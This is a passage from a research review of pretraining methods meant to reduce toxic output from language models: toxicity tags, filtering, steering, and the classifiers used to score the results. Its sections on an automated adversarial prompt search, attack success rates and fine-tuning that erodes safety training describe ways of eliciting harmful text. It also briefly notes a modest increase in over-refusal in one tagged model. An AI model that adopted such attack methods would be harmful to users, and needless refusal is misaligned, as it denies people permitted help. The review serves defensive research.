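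The strictest filter reduced toxic output the most and also damaged toxicity recognition the most. AUC fell by 8.6 points on the hardest round of DynaHate but by only 0.9 on ToxiGen. ToxiGen may understate the damage to recognition of implicit hate, because fine-tuning on it makes its test set fairly easy, as Hartvigsen and colleagues found with HateBERT. DynaHate is more demanding because people wrote its examples to fool a classifier.

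Small differences in the table could be chance, because the team trained most configurations only once. They report AUCs of both 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames for models trained on unfiltered C4. The drop on DynaHate is much larger than this 1.9-point gap, but applying the strictest filter to the Pile lowered the DynaHate score by only 2.8 points, so the size of the loss depends on the corpus.

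*OPT* (2022) had raised the possibility of such a trade-off. Its 175-billion-parameter model produced more toxic text than two comparable models, and the developers suspected that training on unmoderated social media posts had made it better at detecting toxic text and more likely to write it. Longpre and colleagues provide controlled evidence for this suspicion.

The recognition result is encouraging for tagging. Filtered models got worse at recognising toxicity because they lost toxic text. Tagging keeps that text in the training data, so tagged models can still learn from it, but whether they recognise toxicity as well as untagged models is a separate question.

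The generation result applies less directly to tagged models. A model that followed the clean tag perfectly would write like one trained only on clean-tagged text, so the filtered models give a rough idea of what the tag could achieve. They wrote far less toxic text after identity templates, the closest thing in this study to implicit-hate prompts. But Perspective both filtered the documents and scored the outputs, so both steps could have missed polite stereotypes.

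The word list cut toxic output after identity templates from 3.9% to 2.3%, most of the way to the 1.8% that the classifier reached while keeping a similar amount of text. A list of obscenities doesn't match politely worded stereotypes, so much of the measured improvement may be a drop in explicit toxicity. However, documents with obscenities might contain more stereotypes than others, in which case removing them would reduce both explicit toxicity and stereotyping.

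### Adding toxic documents

Li and colleagues instead added toxic text to clean text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25% of the corpus. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

Their argument for doing this starts from a shortage of space inside a network. A network represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

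$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

When toxicity is highly entangled with something harmless, suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, adding examples of rare features reduced their entanglement to near the level of common features. By analogy, a model trained on more toxic text should represent toxicity more separately from other features.

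The larger models showed the same trend, but the average effect was small. The team trained a linear probe on each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens, using 8,960 human-labelled ToxiGen statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. The number of highly accurate heads grew more noticeably, which matters because the steering method acts only on the most accurate ones. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models also got better at answering whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic.

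The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared it with a written instruction and with two kinds of further training: fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell gives the result without 4chan data, followed by the result with 10%:

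| Method | ToxiGen prompts | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 to 49.50 | 31.15 to 46.08 | 2.60 to 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 to 29.07 | 31.00 to 24.84 | 2.62 to 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 to 16.25 | 24.83 to 20.09 | 2.63 to 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 to 2.63 | 13.33 to 7.11 | 2.88 to 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 to 37.62 | 28.00 to 25.78 | 2.68 to 2.71 |
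| DPO | 38.86 to 27.45 | 29.67 to 13.02 | 2.71 to 2.73 |

Adding 4chan posts made the model more toxic by default but easier to control with every method. With weak steering, it was less toxic than MEDA and INST on both sets of prompts and had a lower loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen prompts but raised perplexity by about 84%. The team chose the 10% mix because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering, so the comparison slightly favours their method. Beyond 10%, toxicity under steering rose again.

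The written-instruction row is the most relevant to tagging, because a tag is also text placed before the prompt. The instruction reduced ToxiGen toxicity by 22% in the model trained without 4chan data and by 41% in the model trained with it. On the other prompts, the reduction was almost nothing without 4chan data and 46% with it. This supports the main argument for tagging over filtering, that a model needs to have been trained on toxic text to follow a request to avoid it.

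But the steering method and the written instruction both avoid the main weakness of tagging, which is that a tag records only the tagger's verdict, so a tagged model learns from polite stereotypes marked as clean. The probes were trained on human judgments of ToxiGen statements, including polite ones. If the steering directions came from the same probes, as the description suggests, the ToxiGen results also benefit from labels on the same dataset.

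Li and colleagues trained a separate toxicity probe for each model on rated online comments, then listed the 50 tokens closest to each probe's direction. They counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained with 4chan posts and 6 for the other, and took this as a sign that the first model understood toxicity better. The first list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the second includes "Gay", so the directions may partly represent mentions of a group. Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid mentioning the group altogether, which would probably lower its Perspective toxicity score.

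### Bias after removing or rewriting toxic sentences

All the toxicity scores above come from automatic classifiers, mostly Perspective. Social bias benchmarks provide different evidence because they can detect prejudice in a model that never swears. The 2026 results on such benchmarks come from untagged models, because *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* evaluated its tagged models on harmful requests instead.

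*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested whether toxic training text causes bias by pretraining small models on BabyLM, a small corpus in which about 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences before pretraining significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance to the same extent but did not reduce bias as much, so having less text does not fully explain the improvement.

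This is some of the better evidence that tagging might reduce prejudice as well as swearing. If the sentences a classifier flags contribute a disproportionate share of a model's bias, a clean tag might reduce that bias by steering the model away from such sentences. However, the experiment deleted the sentences, while a tagged model still learns from them and has to keep their influence out of its clean text. A lower bias score also doesn't measure how often a model would write a polite insult.

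In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning, and bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have brought in Llama's own biases. A simpler possibility is that the rewriting made the toxicity implicit, by removing the abusive wording but keeping the hateful meaning. This could matter for recipes like *Safety Pretraining*, which combine tags with rewritten text, although the rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* adds context about why the content is harmful.

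*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models on detoxified text and evaluates them on ToxiGen. In one version, the training text covers hate based on gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but the evaluation also includes hate against disabled people. A similar design would help to test how far a clean tag's effect extends. An experiment could give the clean tag to all stereotypes about one group during pretraining. If the model then wrote fewer of those stereotypes when asked for clean text, it would have learned a broader idea of toxicity than its tags contained.

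## How tagged models respond to prompts chosen to elicit harm

The tests described so far used prompts that researchers took from existing datasets. Someone who wants harmful text from a model can watch its replies and keep changing the prompt until it works. Korbak and colleagues simulated such an adversary for their sentence-tagged model. Other teams gave their tagged models fixed sets of prompts, either openings of web texts or requests for help with something dangerous.

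### An automated search for prompts

Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, to write the hostile prompts. They started with a pool of prompts from the "challenging" part of *RealToxicityPrompts*. In each round, the target model generated 512 replies to each new prompt, and Detoxify scored the replies but not the prompts. The team then gave InstructGPT four prompts from the pool as examples, and it wrote 20 more. Each trial lasted ten rounds, and the team ran ten trials for each model.

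The choice of examples drives the search. If $u(a)$ is the average toxicity of the replies to prompt $a$, the chance of choosing $a$ as an example is

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u(a)}{0.1}\right).$$

InstructGPT therefore tends to imitate the prompts that have drawn the most toxic replies.

After ten rounds, the conditionally trained model's replies were still up to ten times less toxic than the standard model's, averaged over the whole pool of prompts. Every prompt was preceded by the clean tag, so this result applies to a model whose operator uses the tag as intended. Conditional training and filtering were the two most robust methods overall across toxicity, personal data and code style, so the result supports choosing either over standard training more than it supports choosing tags over filtering. Average toxicity also rose from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off,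 so an adversary with more time would elicit more toxic replies. The adversary was a language model from 2022, and a more capable one would presumably do better too.

In the experiment on personal data, the conditionally trained model produced much less personal data on average than the standard model, but the worst prompt listed for it elicited more than the worst one listed for the standard model (0.058 items per character of text, compared with 0.036). For toxicity, the worst prompts and the averages rank the two models the same way.

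The search was also weaker against the tagged model. The standard model's worst prompt had an average score of 0.96, which made it about 15,000 times as likely to be used as an example as a prompt with a score of zero. The tagged model's worst prompt averaged 0.16, which made it only about five times as likely. InstructGPT's examples were therefore mostly effective prompts when it attacked the standard model, but closer to a random selection when it attacked the tagged one.

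A number smaller than 0.1 in the formula would have made the search more selective. The team used 0.001 for personal data and code style. They also chose the number of examples and new prompts to make the standard model's replies as toxic as possible. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from a weaker search rather than a more robust model.

This weakness matters even more for unlikelihood training, the most robust method on toxicity. It uses no tags. The model learns from clean sentences in the ordinary way, but for each token $x_j$ in a toxic sentence, training maximises

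$$\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x_j \mid \text{past}_j)\big),$$

which makes that token less likely in that place. The worst prompt for this model had an average score of only 0.008. At that level the search is practically random, and one of the three worst prompts it found was a single letter. However, the method also proved unusually robust on a fixed set of challenging prompts, so a weak search can't be the whole explanation.

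Unlikelihood training needs no tag during generation, which removes the risk of omitting one. But the model became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, and it averaged 68.8 on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 71.4 for conditional training and 72.1 for standard training. One likely reason is that the method penalises every word in a toxic sentence, including the harmless ones. The method also depends on Detoxify as much as tagging does, because the model trains on any stereotype that Detoxify misses as if it were ordinary text.

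Korbak and colleagues repeated the search on models that switched to conditional training partway through pretraining. The model trained with tags from the start was always more robust than one trained with them for only the last tenth of training, and usually more robust than one trained with them for the last half.

An abusive prompt contradicts the clean tag in front of it, and training methods differ in how well they prepare a model for this. Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences with a very strict threshold, so open abuse almost never followed a clean tag in their training data. Their model therefore had little indication of whether to follow the tag or the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged chunks of 2,000 tokens. A chunk with a low toxicity score can contain one rude line and then continue harmlessly, so their models could learn to continue harmlessly after a rude prompt.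 This might make their clean tag harder to override, but the two teams' results can't show whether it does because they used different prompts and classifiers.

### Harm that the search does not reward

A search that scores replies with Detoxify selects only for toxicity that Detoxify recognises. Suppose one prompt leads to insults and averages a score of 0.5, while another reliably leads to polite stereotypes and averages 0.02. The first prompt is about 120 times as likely to become an example. Over successive rounds, InstructGPT writes more prompts like the first, and the second has almost no influence on the search.

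The bias is weaker against the conditionally trained model because all the scores are low. Its worst prompt would be about four times as likely to become an example as the prompt that leads to stereotypes. But the search still wouldn't favour the stereotypes, and they would count as nearly clean text in the final average. The instruction to InstructGPT probably adds to the bias because it asks for "offensive" completions, which suggests insults more than insinuation.

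The search can find some blunt stereotypes, because Detoxify detects them, but it misses prejudice that depends on irony, context or coded language. Detoxify also scores the reply without the prompt, so it misses cases where the prompt turns a harmless-looking reply into an insinuation.

The tenfold gap is therefore evidence about explicit toxicity. It doesn't show that the tagged model is bad at avoiding implicit toxicity, because a search that rewarded politely worded prejudice might also have found little. An adversary who wanted respectable-sounding propaganda would run that kind of search.

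### Fixed prompts with and without the clean tag

Prabhumoye and colleagues used the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Nobody had selected these to defeat the models under test, and many are harmless, so this is a milder test than a search. Its strength is that the team ran it both with and without the clean tag. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25:

| Model | Standard training | Filtering | INST without the clean tag | INST with the clean tag |
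|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters, less data | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 357 million parameters, more data | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, less data | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, more data | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Without the clean tag, INST keeps only about 9% to 19% of its full reduction in toxicity, and filtering does better in every row. The largest model keeps the most, but one model of that size is not enough to establish a trend.

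The composition of the untagged text may explain why a small benefit remains. INST tags most of the samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or above, so they make up only about 0.6% of the untagged text. It also tags most of the cleanest samples, which make up only about 5%. The remaining 94% or so comes from the middle band. If a model learns to treat untagged text as a separate kind, it learns that kind with most of the worst samples missing, much as after filtering. A prompt without a tag would then lead to text that is less toxic than the worst samples but not especially clean.

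A variant that tagged only 11% of the cleanest samples, leaving much more clean text untagged, fits this explanation fairly well. When the prompt had no tag, it reduced toxicity more than ordinary INST did in three of the four smaller models (by 11% to 13%, compared with 7% to 10%), but it did worse than ordinary INST in all four when the prompt included the clean tag. A developer who expects many people to omit the tag therefore faces a trade-off.

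A persistent adversary can also ask for more than 25 continuations. The clean tag makes toxic text less frequent, but someone who keeps trying can still get it. For the larger of the two 1.3-billion-parameter training runs, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 100 tries would be between 14% and 45% with the clean tag, and between 37% and 84% with standard training. The upper limits assume that all prompts are equally risky ($1-0.86^4 \approx 0.45$ and $1-0.63^4 \approx 0.84$). Some prompts are much riskier than others, so the true values are probably well below these limits.

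Prabhumoye and colleagues tested only the clean tag, so it is unclear how much more toxic the output would be with the toxic tag. How easily an operator can prevent the toxic tag's use depends on the tag's form. Korbak and colleagues used special tokens, which an operator can remove from users' input and block in the model's output. INST's tags are ordinary English sentences, so any user can write one, and removing the exact sentence might not catch a paraphrase.

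A user might also add a toxic tag after the operator's clean one. Each training sample had at most one tag, at the start, so the model never learned which of two conflicting tags to follow.

### Compliance with harmful requests

*Safety Pretraining* tests whether a model helps with harmful requests. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the team turned existing sets of harmful requests into unfinished texts. The full recipe of tags and rewritten data lowered the attack success rate on these texts from 44% to 11%.

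The base models with safety pretraining had much lower attack success rates than the standard model, both with and without SafeBeam, which uses the model's predictions of the tag to discard risky candidate texts. SafeBeam therefore can't account for the whole difference. But the rewritten data could have caused much of the improvement without SafeBeam, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

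The team then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, all of them had attack success rates that the team describes as near zero. Fine-tuning on harmless maths problems undid much of this safety training in the standard model, whose rate nearly quadrupled. If that rate ended at the 38.8% that the team reports for ordinary web data, it started at around 10%, which is low but not quite near zero.

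The results after maths fine-tuning show how the rate changed as the team altered the pretraining data:

| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | about 8% |
| Ordinary web data, with tags only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

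Adding the tags cut the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, the largest relative drop in the table. But the discussion of this step doesn't distinguish between what the model learned from the tags and how SafeBeam used them during generation. This matters because the team released the model publicly, and anyone who downloads it can use ordinary sampling instead of SafeBeam, just as someone using an INST model can leave out the clean tag. Without SafeBeam, any protection has to come from what the model learned in training.

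The tagged model also differed in its instruction tuning, where the team added tags to a small part of the training examples so that the model would continue to interpret the tag correctly. Because the model had tags at both stages, the 8% doesn't show what pretraining tags would achieve alone.

The comparison between 8% and 30% probably overstates the benefit of early tagging. The team describes the model at 30% as having had standard pretraining, which would mean that it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. It is fairer to compare how much the tags lowered each model's rate, and early tagging still has the larger effect by this measure. Adding tags only in instruction tuning lowered the rate by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while adding them in pretraining lowered it by roughly 60%, from 20.0% to about 8%.

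A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. The team checked for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining maintained or improved helpfulness, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal.

### Introducing the tags earlier or later

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* separates SafeBeam from ordinary sampling more clearly. The team trained three models that got the tags and rewritten data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth on safe text alone. They tested all four after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on maths problems.

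Among the base models, a start at 0% was best with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, a start at 20% or 60% was best, and the model trained on safe text alone was the least safe. The same starts were best after instruction tuning, and a start at 0% was still best with SafeBeam after maths fine-tuning.

The best starting point for ordinary sampling after maths fine-tuning is less clear. The paper's recommendation is 20% to 60% in the abstract, about 20% in the discussion of results, and 0% or 20% in a figure caption. Only 20% appears in all three, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer, but this overlap is weak evidence that 20% is the exact optimum. The reported variation appears to cover repeated sampling from each model, not repeated pretraining, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance in a single training run.

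The team suggests that early interventions may interfere with learning basic language, while later ones can build on concepts that the model has already formed. Their capability tests don't support the idea of interference. The model with interventions from the start had the highest average score on standard benchmarks, 37.2%, compared with 36.7% when interventions began 20% of the way through training, 35.6% when they began at 60%, and 36.1% for safe text alone. These differences are small. Later interventions could still benefit from building on concepts the model has already formed.

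Starting earlier also means more tagged and rewritten text, but the team replies that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. That is a good answer for ordinary sampling, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better than starting at 0%. It doesn't work for the SafeBeam results, because the model with the most tagged text was also the safest.

Against optimised attacks, which an algorithm tailors to each model, SafeBeam worked best when the interventions began at 20% or 60%. The best starting point for ordinary harmful requests may therefore not be the best one against a determined adversary.

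### Refusing a request and avoiding prejudice

Attack success rates don't cover stereotypes that appear in answers to harmless questions. For example, a model might get credit for refusing to write a leaflet against immigrants, but still blame immigrants when someone asks why the neighbourhood they moved to has declined.

Even when a test includes requests for hateful text, its overall attack success rate is a poor measure of how often the model complies with them. Suppose 25 of 500 requests ask for prejudiced statements and the rest ask for help with fraud, hacking, violence and so on. An attack success rate of 8% would mean 40 successes, which could include all 25 of the prejudiced statements or none of them.

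The results for filtering suggest that a model that writes less toxic text isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks. Filtered models wrote less toxic text in experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Prabhumoye and colleagues. In *Safety Pretraining*, however, training on only the safest documents raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that a model that has never seen unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. The increase is modest, and the models differ in size and training, so these results don't prove that filtering always reduces toxicity while making attacks more successful.

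Safety pretraining may also reduce prejudice, because its refusal data covers harassment and discrimination and its rewritten pages explain the harm in racist material. In one example, a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that the killings often had to do with racism. A model that learns from many such texts might write fewer stereotypes in ordinary conversation, but its attack success rate doesn't measure that.

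## How the outputs are scored and what a decisive test would compare

Scoring can show that a model writes fewer stereotypes only if the scorer can detect them. In both of the main experiments with toxicity tags, however, the same classifier assigned the tags and scored the outputs. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify for both tasks, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective.

### One classifier in two roles

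In the invented corpus of 100,000 segments, the tagger gave the clean tag to 96,840 segments, of which 1,800 were harmful. Suppose a model asked for clean text reproduces these tagged segments in exact proportion. If the same tagger then scored the output at the same threshold, it would find no harm, because it had already passed every segment. A perfect scorer would find harm in 1.86% of them.

| Scorer | Full corpus | Clean-tagged text | Apparent reduction |
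|---|---|---|---|
| The tagger | 3.16% | 0% | 100% |
| A perfect scorer | 4.00% | 1.86% | 54% |
| A perfect scorer, implicit toxicity only | 2.00% | 1.65% | 17% |

Real outputs don't score exactly zero. A model writes new sentences and follows the tag imperfectly, so some of its text crosses the threshold, especially after a hostile prompt. Both teams also scored text differently from how they tagged it. Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences but scored whole samples, and they reported an average score, which is above zero even for harmless text. Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged samples of 2,000 tokens but scored continuations of at most 20. A rude sentence that barely affects the score of a long sample can dominate the score of a short continuation.

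This second mismatch may be larger than Prabhumoye and colleagues intended. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Prabhumoye and colleagues' figures imply about five characters per token, so a 2,000-token sample has about 10,000 characters. If the limit applied when they tagged their corpus, each tag reflected only about the first 5% of its sample, and a sample tagged as clean could contain overt abuse after that point.

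A score above zero mostly reflects toxicity that the classifier recognises, plus some false positives, so it doesn't mean that the scorer has detected toxicity that the tagger missed.

The same problem affects research on filtering. Among 223 papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered pretraining data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. They argue that when one tool does both, a model that inherits the tool's errors gets a good score. Their position paper has no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much any particular result would change under another scorer.

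### What the 0.97 correlation measures

Prabhumoye and colleagues defend using Perspective by citing its correlation of 0.97 with human ratings. The figure comes from *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022). In that study, Wang, Ping and colleagues took 300 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a quarter of them toxic, and generated 25 continuations per prompt with each of 19 models. For each prompt and model, they kept only the continuation with the highest Perspective score. Five people rated each of the 5,700 texts, and the team averaged the ratings for each model.

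The correlation is therefore calculated from 19 pairs of averages. It shows that models with higher Perspective scores also got worse ratings from people, which is useful for ranking models. It is weak evidence of whether Perspective and people agree on a given text, because averaging over 300 texts removes most of the disagreement.

An extreme example makes the point. Suppose that the models' true average toxicity varies with a standard deviation of 0.08. Suppose also that the Perspective score and the human rating of a single text each differ from its model's average by about 0.4, independently of each other. The correlations would be

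$$r_{\text{texts}} = \frac{0.08^2}{0.08^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.04, \qquad r_{\text{averages}} = \frac{0.08^2}{0.08^2+0.4^2/300} \approx 0.92.$$

Agreement on single texts is certainly better than 0.04 in reality, but a correlation between averages can't establish how good it is.

Constant errors also don't affect a correlation. If people found five more harmful texts per hundred than Perspective did in every model's output, the correlation wouldn't change.

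For implicit toxicity, the bigger problem is how the team selected the texts. Raters see only the continuation with the highest Perspective score out of 25, so if the 25 include one insult and six polite stereotypes, the raters probably see only the insult.

The defence still has some merit. None of the 19 models had toxicity tags, but 14 relied on training text that the researchers had selected with Perspective, and human ratings still tracked its scores. Optimising for Perspective can therefore reduce toxicity that people notice, at least in the texts that Perspective scores as most toxic.

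### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined agreement on individual texts. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared it with versions trained without documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They also tried an output filter, which generates up to four samples and uses a separate BERT classifier to choose one with a low score. Another method they tried was PPLM, which Xu and colleagues also tested. At least three people rated each of 300 samples per method.

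On averages, the study supports Wang and colleagues, since human ratings and Perspective scores fell together. Agreement on individual texts was much weaker. The table shows how well each classifier's ranking of the texts matched the human one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
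| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Output filter only | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM only | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

After the strictest data filter, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell by 0.19, but the BERT classifier's fell by only 0.05. We would expect this if filtering with Perspective had removed much of the toxicity that Perspective detects and left other kinds. But the rest of the table doesn't support a simple rule. The BERT classifier's scores agreed well with human ratings even on text it had selected, and PPLM improved Perspective's agreement with human ratings.

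Welbl and colleagues were mainly concerned with false positives. When strongly detoxified models produced texts with a Perspective score above 0.75, people judged most of them to be harmless. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. After strong detoxification, a further drop in the score could just mean that the model mentions gay people less often.

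Scorer bias can also distort a comparison between prompts. With the strictest filter, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human ratings averaged 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

The study shows that agreement between a scorer and people can change when the model changes, so a correlation measured on untagged models may not hold for tagged ones. It doesn't measure how many stereotypes Perspective missed, and Welbl and colleagues say they don't address such harms.

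### A second classifier

The obvious remedy is to score the outputs with a different classifier. A low miss rate is not quite what matters here, because the second classifier has to catch the texts that the *tagger* missed. If the tagger misses a share $m_T$ of harmful texts and the second classifier misses a smaller share $m_S$, the second one must catch at least

$$1 - \frac{m_S}{m_T}$$

of the texts that the tagger missed. The minimum applies when both classifiers have trouble with the same texts.

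On ToxiGen, Wen and colleagues measured miss rates of 72% for Perspective, 68% for OpenAI's Moderation, and 34% for a classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen. The fine-tuned classifier must therefore have caught at least 53% of the statements that Perspective missed, while Moderation may have caught as few as 6% of them.

*Get more for less* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.60 between Perspective and Moderation scores on 10,000 texts. The two disagree a lot, but that doesn't mean either is good at detecting what the other misses.

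Classifiers from different developers can also share a definition of toxicity. Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that it therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of what counts as toxic. Scoring a Perspective-tagged model with Detoxify would be better than using Perspective for both tagging and scoring, but it wouldn't be an independent check. The evaluation by Surana and colleagues has a similar problem, because their steering method used two small models fine-tuned on Jigsaw's comment data and Perspective scored the results.

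Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who wants to repeat Prabhumoye and colleagues' evaluation with the original scorer has less than three months left. An exact repeat may already be impossible, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without clearly separating its versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts* in which about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed in the other direction.

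Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will allow comparisons with old results, but they don't cover text from new models. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. Public weights would also let other researchers reproduce both the tags and the scores.

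### A language model as judge

Recent accuracy figures for language-model judges are high, but they concern hate speech in general. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 98.7% of the English sentences in *HateCheck* and agreed with people on 93.25% of 400 items from a new dataset. Both figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy, because *HateCheck* has been public for years and contains many openly abusive sentences, and the new dataset derives partly from it. GPT-4o-mini also produced the reference labels for the tagger in *Safety Pretraining*, so it would be a poor judge of that paper's model.

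*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker result on 7,838 texts. Its judge matched the human label in 86.4% of cases, with a recall of 91.8%. The judge labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful, or about 18% of the harmless texts, as calculated from the reported figures.

An 18% false positive rate is a serious problem when harm is rare. If 1.86% of outputs are harmful, a judge with that rate would flag about 19% of all outputs, and more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Ordinary text about cooking or car repair would presumably cause fewer false positives than a hate-speech dataset. But the false positive rate matters most for text about minorities, where it could easily stay high.

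The best figures here for implicit hate are older and incomplete. The prompted language model in Wen and colleagues' comparison missed only about a tenth of implicit hate, but they tested it only on toxic texts. According to Surana and colleagues, later work found that GPT-4o often misinterprets hate expressed through metaphor and that specialised safety models often miss it. Newer models may well do better, but somebody has to check that on the kind of text the test will produce.

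Plain agreement rates are a bad way to do so. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The useless judge gets a kappa of 0. The judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* gets about 0.73, calculated from its published counts, which is decent. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) notes that studies in its field mostly report correlations instead, and recommends validating a judge separately for each model, prompt and setting. Agreement between two language models is no substitute for this, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

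### Human raters

Human ratings are the best available standard, but they are imperfect too, because raters disagree. Welbl and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 among their raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters found it unclear whether sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions and quotations of toxic text should count as toxic. Sarcasm and discriminatory opinions are common forms of implicit toxicity, so agreement could be even lower on implicitly toxic outputs, which matter most here.

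Welbl and colleagues asked raters to judge only the continuation, but to read it together with the prompt. In their example, the prompt begins "Poor people don't deserve to live", and the continuation "in nice houses" is harmless alone but toxic in context. A test of tagged models should keep this rule and add explicit guidance on stereotypes, irony and political opinions. It should also recruit some raters from the targeted groups and some who know the relevant coded language. The analysis can report how results vary between raters, because a majority vote would discard coded language that only one of three raters recognised.

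In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of raters said that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. This is a good reason to have a language model screen all the outputs first. People could then check every output it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many toxic outputs it missed. This model should come from a different developer than the tagger and shouldn't have been used to label the training data.

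### Models, tags and prompts to compare

The test needs at least four models with the same architecture and the same number of training tokens:

| Model | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | The full corpus | Shows how much harm there is to reduce |
| Filtered | Only text that the tagger considers clean | Shows the effect of removing what the tagger recognises |
| Tagged | The full corpus with clean and toxic tags | The method under test |
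| Randomly tagged | The full corpus with the same tags, shuffled | Shows whether the mere presence of tags has an effect |

The filter has to use the same tagger and threshold as the tags, unlike in Prabhumoye and colleagues' comparison.

If the tags are English sentences, the researchers should also put the clean tag before the untagged model's prompts to measure the effect of the tag's wording. Random tags don't fully control for this, because training on them teaches a model to ignore their wording.

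Both tagged models would generate text with the clean tag, with no tag and with the toxic tag. Some prompts should mention a group neutrally, some should be openly abusive, and some should hint at a stereotype. New prompts would be more reliable than ToxiGen's, which developers have already used to train classifiers. The tagger and an independent scorer would then rate the same outputs, without information about which model wrote them.

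Surana and colleagues' experiment shows why the conditions have to match. Their steered model wrote 20 tokens after ordinary web prompts and 30 after ToxiGen prompts, so the extra length may explain part of the small drop in safety. They also describe running only the steered model on ToxiGen. Without the unsteered model's results on the same prompts, we can't tell how much harm the method prevented there.

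One expectation is that the model copies the tagger's blind spots, and the other is that it learns a broader idea of toxicity. In the invented example, they predict these shares of implicit toxicity in text on ordinary topics:

| Model and tag | Copied blind spots | Broader idea of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 2% | 2% |
| Randomly tagged, any tag | 2% | 2% |
| Filtered | 1.65% | 1.65% |
| Tagged, no tag | about 2% | about 2% |
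| Tagged, clean tag | 1.65% | well below 1.65% |
| Tagged, toxic tag | 13% | up to 40% |

The tagger's own score for the clean-tag outputs would be close to zero in both columns.

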